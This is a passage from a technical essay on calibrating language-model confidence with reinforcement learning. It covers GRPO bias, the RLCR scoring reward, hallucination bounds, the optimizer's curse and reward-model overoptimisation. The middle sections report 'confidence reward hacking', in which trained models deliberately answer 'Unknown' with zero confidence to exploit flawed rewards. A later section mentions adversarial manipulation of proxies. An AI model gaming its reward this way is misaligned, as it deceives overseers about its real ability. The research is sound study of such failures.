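Reinforcement learning can also stop a model's sampling frequencies from expressing its beliefs. Suppose a calibrated base model faces many similar questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. It gives A 60% of the time, and A is right for 60% of the questions. If the model has no way of telling which questions are the exceptions, the expected reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises the odds of A from 1.5 to

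1.5 × exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.1) = 1.5 × e² ≈ 11

which means that it gives A about 92% of the time and B 8%.

| Policy | Gives answer A | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 52% |
| Trained with β = 1 | 65% | 53% |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 92% | 58% |
| Trained with β = 0.05 | 99% | 60% |

The table shows why developers accept this sharpening. A model that gets one attempt does best by always choosing the likelier answer, so its accuracy rises as it gives that answer more often. But anyone who measures confidence by repeated sampling will see 92% agreement on an answer that is right 60% of the time. The right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalise this gap, as log loss would.

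These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. They also hold only if the reward tracks the truth, which it may not when it comes from a learned reward model.

Information about the 60/40 split may remain elsewhere in the network, where a probe could detect it. It may also appear in the model's stated confidence, if training rewards the model for reporting it.

### When the algorithm adds a bias

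Even a reward that favours honest probabilities can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

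advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

The researchers used GRPO to train a model on events whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The model outputs a probability p̂ that an event will happen. Its reward is log p̂ if the event happens and log(1 − p̂) if it doesn't, so reporting its actual estimate gives the highest reward on average.

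Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group undermines this. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time and the model's predictions cluster closely around 70%. When the event happens, a slightly higher prediction increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.7. When it doesn't, a slightly higher prediction reduces the reward at a rate of 1/0.3. Without the division, these effects cancel when weighted by how often each case occurs (0.7/0.7 = 0.3/0.3), so the prediction doesn't move. But a steeper slope also spreads out the rewards within a group, so dividing by their standard deviation removes the difference in slope. This leaves an upward push with weight 0.7 and a downward push with weight 0.3. The upward push is stronger wherever the predictions cluster, so they rise to the highest value allowed.

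Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of event. GRPO drove predictions to the maximum for categories with a true probability above 50% and to the minimum for those below. They then used data from a laboratory experiment to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. The table also includes PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

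| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Removing the division therefore fixed almost all the miscalibration without reducing accuracy. The figure of 0.292 may be higher than a careful engineer would get. GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but the researchers continued training to see where the predictions would settle.

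Removing the division works here because the underlying reward is a proper scoring rule. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, the model still has an incentive to guess without the division.

### A preference for confident wording

RLHF adds another source of overconfidence, because the reward model may give higher rewards to answers that sound sure. Leng and colleagues tested this by attaching a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low one (0 to 3) to an identical copy. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as the worse of two. When the better of two different answers had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models ranked the worse answer first much more often than they did without scores.

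Models trained on preferences show a similar tendency. Leng and colleagues asked two models, each tested before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Both used a wide range of ratings before the training and gave mostly high ones after it.

To test whether the reward model was also a cause, the researchers retrained one to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to train Llama 3 8B. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model's calibration error was 6.4 points lower than after ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

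It is less clear whether human raters share the preference, because this work tested only reward models. Preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalised from something else. Raters' liking for confident prose is a plausible source, but these experiments can't confirm it.

Conversation also distorts models' confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites research showing that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. It also cites evidence that RLHF can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

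### A calibrated model still states falsehoods

Undoing all four effects would not make a model truthful. Kalai and Vempala prove that a base model that predicts text with calibrated probabilities must invent some facts, even if its training data contain no errors.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. A classic statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then implies that about 20% of future birthday statements will be about people whose birthday never appears in the data. A calibrated model has to produce such statements about as often as they occur in real text. Since it cannot work out these dates, it will nearly always get them wrong.

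The original theorem covers text generated without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extend it to questions and allow "I don't know" as a valid response. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ.

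The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from patterns. It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, or errors about national capitals, which appear many times in the data. It also doesn't readily explain invented references to books and articles, because most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a network's imperfect storage of such facts.

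Models can also avoid the bound by becoming miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents a fact, but it predicts text poorly, so its δ is large. Kalai and Vempala similarly interpret GPT-4's plots as showing a loss of calibration in exchange for fewer invented facts. The plots support this only loosely, because they show probabilities on multiple-choice questions, while the theorem concerns freely written text.

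A model that is miscalibrated in this sense can still state its confidence honestly. An assistant that declines to give birthdays it doesn't know no longer matches the frequencies of its training text, but its stated confidence is calibrated if it states 95% confidence in the birthdays it does give and is right about 95% of the time. A model can also be calibrated while almost always being wrong, for example if it answers every obscure birthday question with a random date and a stated confidence of 0.3%.

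## Changing the reward so that honest confidence pays

An objective can stay a single fixed number and still reward a model for reporting its uncertainty honestly. The grader scores both the answer and the model's stated confidence in it, then combines the two scores. The formula for combining them needs care, because some plausible formulas reward a model for failing on purpose.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

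Damani and colleagues have a model reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. A checker sets a to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

R = a − (q − a)²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer at full confidence, −1 for a wrong answer at full confidence, and 0 for a wrong answer at zero confidence.

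If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so for any given answer the model maximizes its average reward by stating its real chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% confidence earns an average reward of 0.09, while claiming certainty earns 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.4. The model still has a reason to guess, since 0.09 is more than 0, but the guess now comes with an honest confidence level, so a user who needs 75% confidence can ignore it.

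RLCR still sharpens the model's choice of answers. In the earlier example with two possible answers, A was right 60% of the time and B 40%. With honest confidences, the expected reward under RLCR is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. The gap is 0.2, the same as under a right-or-wrong reward, so at a given KL penalty the trained model favours A just as heavily. The 60% now appears in the model's stated confidence instead of in how often it samples A.

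### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from their modified version of HotpotQA, the multi-paragraph question set described earlier. They tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The last three columns are averages over those six datasets.

| Model and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
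|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. However, most of the fall in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 could come from the model learning how often it is right overall. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated that confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235.

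Only the last step, from 0.235 to 0.21, requires telling right answers from wrong ones. In the decomposition of the Brier score given earlier, the discrimination term is about 0.025, roughly a tenth of its value under perfect discrimination. The AUROC of 0.69 is also moderate, and lower than the 0.72 that the RLVR model's token probabilities reached without any calibration training.

On the other datasets, the ECE was still large at 0.21, but discrimination carried over better than it did for the second network. The model's confidences also remained inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. If only one answer can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers across repeated attempts should add up to no more than 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

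Some of the improvement might have come from the prompt, which included an instruction to analyse uncertainty. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving the RLVR model the same prompt, which lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its average output fell from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore caused most of the improvement, and a developer who wants short outputs can skip the analysis and keep most of the benefit.

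Training on mathematics problems instead gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, at almost the same accuracy. Another version was first trained to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This step improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other kinds of question from 51% to 44%.

Training for calibration may reduce accuracy. In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), RLCR's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 2 points lower than RLVR's on Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points lower on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One possible cause is that a calibrated model with chance of success p has an expected reward of p² under RLCR, compared with p under RLVR. Raising the chance of success on a hard question from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.1 under RLVR. The best policy is the same under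 both, but RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions.

### When failing on purpose pays

An engineer who cared more about calibration might double the Brier penalty or replace it with log loss. For any given answer, the model would still maximize its expected reward by reporting its true confidence, but a worse answer could now have a higher expected reward than a better one. The table shows the expected rewards when the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right.

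| Reward | Best answer, stating 30% | Best answer, stating 100% | Deliberately wrong answer, stating 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| RLCR | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | −0.12 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Correctness with log loss | −0.31 | −∞ | 0 |

In the last two rows, the model does best by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. It can easily do this by answering "Unknown", which a grader that checks for a match with the correct answer will mark as wrong. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

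If the Brier penalty has weight k, an honest attempt earns p − kp(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, the model does better to fail on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss, an honest attempt earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below about 65%. At k = 1, the weight in RLCR, an honest attempt never earns less than zero.

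Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that f never falls as confidence rises and g never rises, that stating c = p is optimal, and that the expected reward for honesty never falls as p rises. They prove that all three hold exactly when some function h(c), never positive, satisfies

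f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c)

and f is at least as large as g as c approaches zero.

The two equations make honesty optimal. Together they give the expected reward a slope of h(c)(c − p), so the reward never falls as c rises towards p and never rises once c exceeds p. The final condition removes the incentive to fail. The expected reward for honesty changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one at the same confidence. The gap between f and g never shrinks as confidence rises, so an engineer need only check it near zero confidence.

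RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the penalty fails because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1, while a wrong one earns 0. Log loss also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. The plain right-or-wrong reward passes only in a weak sense, because it doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

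To test whether models learn to exploit these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets. They removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which introduces bias. The table gives the accuracy after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
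| RLCR | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness with log loss | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Correctness with log loss at weight 0.19 | 31% | 53% | 63% | 21% | 65% |
| Brier penalty or log loss alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two flawed mixtures wiped out accuracy on DeepMath at every level of difficulty. On HotpotQA-Modified, where some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them, log loss cut accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions and by nine tenths on hard ones. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

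The thresholds don't fully predict where hacking occurs. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only about a third of the time, well below both thresholds, yet doubling the Brier penalty didn't reduce its accuracy. A flawed reward may therefore seem safe when tested on one dataset but still badly damage a model trained on another. Tan and colleagues leave explaining when hacking occurs to future work.

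Log loss is safe at a low enough weight if confidence can't reach zero. At a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence above 1/203. Tan and colleagues recommend keeping confidence between 1/203 and 202/203, although the model they tested kept its accuracy without this restriction.

### Announcing the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a confidence threshold t with each question, instead of asking it for a percentage. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is therefore 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (their paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3) and 9 at t = 0.9. By the rule for abstentions given earlier, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

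Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question. If it is hidden, a bold model will score higher under some penalties and a cautious one under others. If it is stated, the best policy at every threshold t is to answer whenever the probability of being correct, p, exceeds t. An auditor can test whether a model follows this policy by asking it the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

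They proposed the scheme for benchmarks, but it can also serve as a training reward, and it turns out to be closely related to RLCR. Suppose a model states its confidence c before it knows the threshold. The grader then counts it as having answered at every threshold below c and as having declined at every threshold above c. Averaging the scores with a weight w(t) on each threshold gives

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

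With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these integrals are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which are the RLCR rewards for right and wrong answers. RLCR is therefore an average of announced-threshold tests. Tan and colleagues prove that any continuous, non-negative weighting with a finite integral gives a reward that a model can't game by failing on purpose. Conversely, every such reward is an average of this kind plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, with the amount for right answers at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

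An engineer can choose the weights to suit the users. RLCR puts three quarters of its weight on thresholds below 50%, where the penalty for a wrong answer is small. With equal weights, high thresholds count for more, and the reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

The choice of reward affects which errors in confidence are penalised most. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, stating 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. Under equal weights, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05. An ideal learner would state 70% under either reward, but a real one makes mistakes, and equal weights push those mistakes towards underconfidence. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models.

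Equal weights lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33%, compared with 53% under the right-or-wrong reward, even though the equal-weight reward gives no incentive to fail. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

### Other ways to set up the training

The incentive to fail on purpose disappears if training can't change the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write its answer first, then trains only the confidence that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10. This makes it safe to use the log score alone, which destroyed accuracy when Tan and colleagues trained answers and confidence together. To calculate the score, *Rewarding Doubt* rescales the confidence to between 0 and 1 and keeps it slightly away from both ends, so the penalty stays finite.

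Before training, Llama 3 8B answered 63% of questions correctly on the trivia set TriviaQA, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. The paper reports that training substantially improved calibration, including on tasks the model had not trained on. The method does not change the model's answers, so it suits a model that already answers well. RLCR, by contrast, can teach a model to reason and to judge its reasoning in the same training run.

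Calibrated confidence can also help a system decide when to gather more information. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the same log reward in a system for diagnosing four abdominal diseases. One agent names the most likely diagnosis and states its confidence. A second agent reads both and either orders another test or commits to a diagnosis. The researchers trained the confidence with GRPO, whose standard form can push probabilities to extremes under a log reward, as the previous section explained, so anyone reusing the design should check for extreme probabilities.

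A single outcome is a noisy target for confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right still gets marked as simply right or wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) compares RLCR with methods that use a group of attempts at the same question, including one that gives equal weight to the group and the individual outcome. With a squared penalty and n independent attempts, the expected penalty against the group's average is

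(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The best q is still p, and the noise shrinks as n grows. But every attempt at a question then has the same target, so the model gets no reward for recognising which attempts went wrong.

The squaring also matters. If the penalty were the plain distance |q − a|, its expected value would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, a straight line in q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 100% confidence would then minimize the expected penalty.

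### Stating several possible answers

Some questions have several right answers, or too little information to settle on one. For these, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. Averaging over three answers gives each answer's Brier penalty a weight of one third, below the safe limit of 1.

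Qwen3-8B was trained to list diagnoses for cases from DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses may be plausible for each case. Its lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three samples from a single-answer model trained with ordinary RLCR, and a list took less than half as many tokens as the three samples. But the first diagnosis in the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Both were very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 for the first diagnosis in the list and 0.02 for the single answer.

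On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the method made calibration worse. The ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Lower confidences would have received a higher reward, but training can reinforce only outputs the model samples, and exploration did not overcome this tendency.

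### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and RLCR would still reward high confidence in that answer. Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, asks the model for its confidence in the answer, q, and its confidence in the reasoning, s. It starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts 0.4(q − s)² when the answer is right and 0.15s² when it is wrong. The method does not check the reasoning itself. The table compares results for models trained on mathematics problems, averaged over six benchmarks of other kinds of problems.

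| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR on both models and slightly more accurate. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, neither method's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

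A control experiment by Lee and Lee supports the same point. They randomly shuffled the confidences that Qwen2.5-7B gave after RL-ARC training among its answers. The Brier score on the unfamiliar benchmarks rose only from 0.26 to 0.27, while the RLVR model's was 0.50. They rightly conclude that the confidences carry some information about individual answers, but nearly all of the improvement over RLVR remained after the shuffling, so it must come from stating lower confidence in general.

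RL-ARC's reward isn't a strictly proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is about 47%. This is because the two extra penalties conflict. Matching s to q avoids the first, while setting s to zero avoids the second, so the best compromise lowers both s and q slightly. The three-point bias matters little in practice, and deliberately failing still doesn't increase the expected reward.

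This bias doesn't explain why the method works. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, the ECE on unfamiliar benchmarks was slightly lower still, at 0.15. In that version, a model could avoid the extra penalty by always stating s = 0, and its best q would be the same as under RLCR. The improvement probably comes from what the model learns during training rather than from a change in the best policy.

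### What the learned confidence tracks

These rewards determine what a model should report, but the model still needs a basis for estimating p. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what that basis is. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The training was supervised, with a squared-error loss, and used a probe on the model's activations and small adjustments to the network. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training.

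Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Part of the difference may come from comparing stated confidence with a probe's predictions.

The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, answer consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

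consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. It doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a model that gives 97% probability to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

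On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were less familiar, the predictions followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The model's predictions were far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

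The same pattern appeared across datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The further a test question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions tracked consistency. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two skills: detecting how settled their own answer is, which works on any subject, and remembering how well they do on particular topics, much as an outside observer could. A false belief can be just as settled as a true one, so the first skill can't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. Repeated sampling can't reveal them either, but the problem may be harder to notice in a trained model, because its confidence looks excellent on questions like those it trained on.

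The study used small models that answered without reasoning, and it didn't use reinforcement learning. Models trained with RLCR may learn something different, since they can examine their reasoning before stating a confidence. Still, the study's results fit the pattern in Damani and colleagues' experiment, where calibration was nearly perfect on familiar questions and much worse on unfamiliar ones. The lesson for developers is to train a system on the subjects where it will work and to test its confidence on subjects it hasn't seen.

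### Questions without an answer key

All of these methods need someone or something to mark the answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, singles out calibration among its examples because the model can't compute the calibration target on its own. Training confidence to match agreement between repeated answers would remove the need for an answer key, but it would teach the model only the consistency signal that Yax and colleagues describe.

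Even with an answer key, the model learns to predict the grader's mark, which may be wrong. If a grader wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is certain and correct earns the highest average reward by stating 90% confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues accept a TriviaQA answer if its word-overlap score with a listed answer is above 0.5, so their model learns the chance of passing that test. Tan and colleagues list such grading errors among the limitations of their work.

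When a question can't be answered from the information given, for example because the necessary paragraph is missing, a model could honestly reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. A grader that compares answers with the key will mark the first response wrong and penalise its confidence, so training on its scores encourages guessing. Tan and colleagues leave open which response developers should encourage.

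Long answers mix true and false statements. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a biography could be counted as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they note that counting its errors would be more natural. Under the strict rule, a biography of 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of counting as right. A reader given an honest overall confidence of 36% would learn little about which claims to check. Tan and colleagues describe work that instead attaches a confidence to every sentence and applies a log reward to each, but this requires a judge that can check every sentence.

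For advice, style or a choice between competing goals, there may be no fact to check an answer against. Developers can still score answers by whether people approve of them, but RLCR would then teach the model to state the probability that a rater will approve. That probability could be perfectly calibrated even if the raters are wrong about what serves them. If a reward model replaces the raters, training can also steer the model towards answers that the reward model overrates, and the model would learn to be confident in those answers.

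## Why the best-scoring option is usually overrated

A system that can't check how good its options really are has to rely on estimates, such as a reward model's scores. The option with the highest estimate tends to be overrated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an analyst estimates the value of 100 projects that are all worth 0. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and its random error has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5, so an analyst who picks that project will expect about 2.5 and get 0. The chosen project is usually one whose error happened to be large and positive.

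*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect grows slowly with the number of options. If every option is truly worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse without removing it. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a distance Δ apart. At Δ = 1, the option with the highest estimate was the best 73% of the time, but its true value was still 0.54 below its estimate on average. The original article reported 0.22 because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

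Now suppose the true values of the 100 projects also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest one averages 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5. Half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences, so on average half of the winner's lead is real, and the chosen project is worth about 1.8. Choosing by estimate is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an average of 0.

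Bayes' rule corrects the estimate. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and errors are normal with variance σ², then an option with estimate V has an expected true value of

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (V − m)

Here the fraction is one half, so the estimate of 3.5 shrinks to the correct 1.8. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the analyst needs the average true value for a given estimate, which the formula gives. The formula stays correct after the analyst picks the best-scoring option, because that choice depends only on the estimates.

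Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction doesn't change which option comes first, but the order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. These nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. Shrinkage therefore keeps about 7% of each label's distance from the average and values the box marked 60 at 49.4, just below the box marked 50. The box marked 50 was the best choice, since the other nine each held 45 coins.

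### When shrinkage gives the wrong answer

The correction works only if the prior and the noise model are right. Suppose the analyst halves every estimate, but the projects' true values have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The winner will look worth 2.8, the analyst will correct this to 1.4, and its true value will be about 0.6.

The shape of the error distribution matters too. Suppose the true values again have a standard deviation of 1. The errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% their standard deviation is 10. Bayes' rule then gives:

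| Estimate | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An estimate of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error, so an option with that estimate has a lower expected value than one with an estimate of 3. An analyst who ignored the rare large errors would halve the estimate of 10 to 5 and choose that option.

A reward model's scores come without a prior or an error distribution. Halving all of them would have the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't identify which scores are less reliable. Identifying those scores requires a separate measure of uncertainty for each answer, which ensembles and Bayesian reward models try to provide.

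Experts still overlook the optimizer's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) sampled 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from the past decade of *Management Science*, which also published Smith and Winkler's article. All but two estimated a policy's benefits with a method that tends to exaggerate them because of the curse.

### Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse explains why the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate, but not why optimisation would make outcomes worse. In the examples with normal errors, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value. Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

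Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an existing classification of the ways the best-scoring option can be overrated. Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random noise, and their formula for it is essentially the shrinkage formula. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the proxy and the true reward are no longer correlated. For example, longer answers may have been better in all the comparisons that annotators saw, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Well-informed answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak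 to attempt.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a good proxy can do harm. A model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's normal output, the score has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. But the rare answer C has the highest score and the lowest quality. Suppose an engineer now uses best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The averages become:

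| n | 1 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| True quality | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

A few extra samples help because they make it likely that A will be available and chosen over B. With many samples, C is almost always available and is chosen instead. The true reward then falls while the proxy continues to rise, which is called overoptimisation.

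### Measuring overoptimisation with a "gold" model

Tracing this curve for a real language model would require people to rate its answers at many levels of optimisation, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

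The gold score rose at first and later fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

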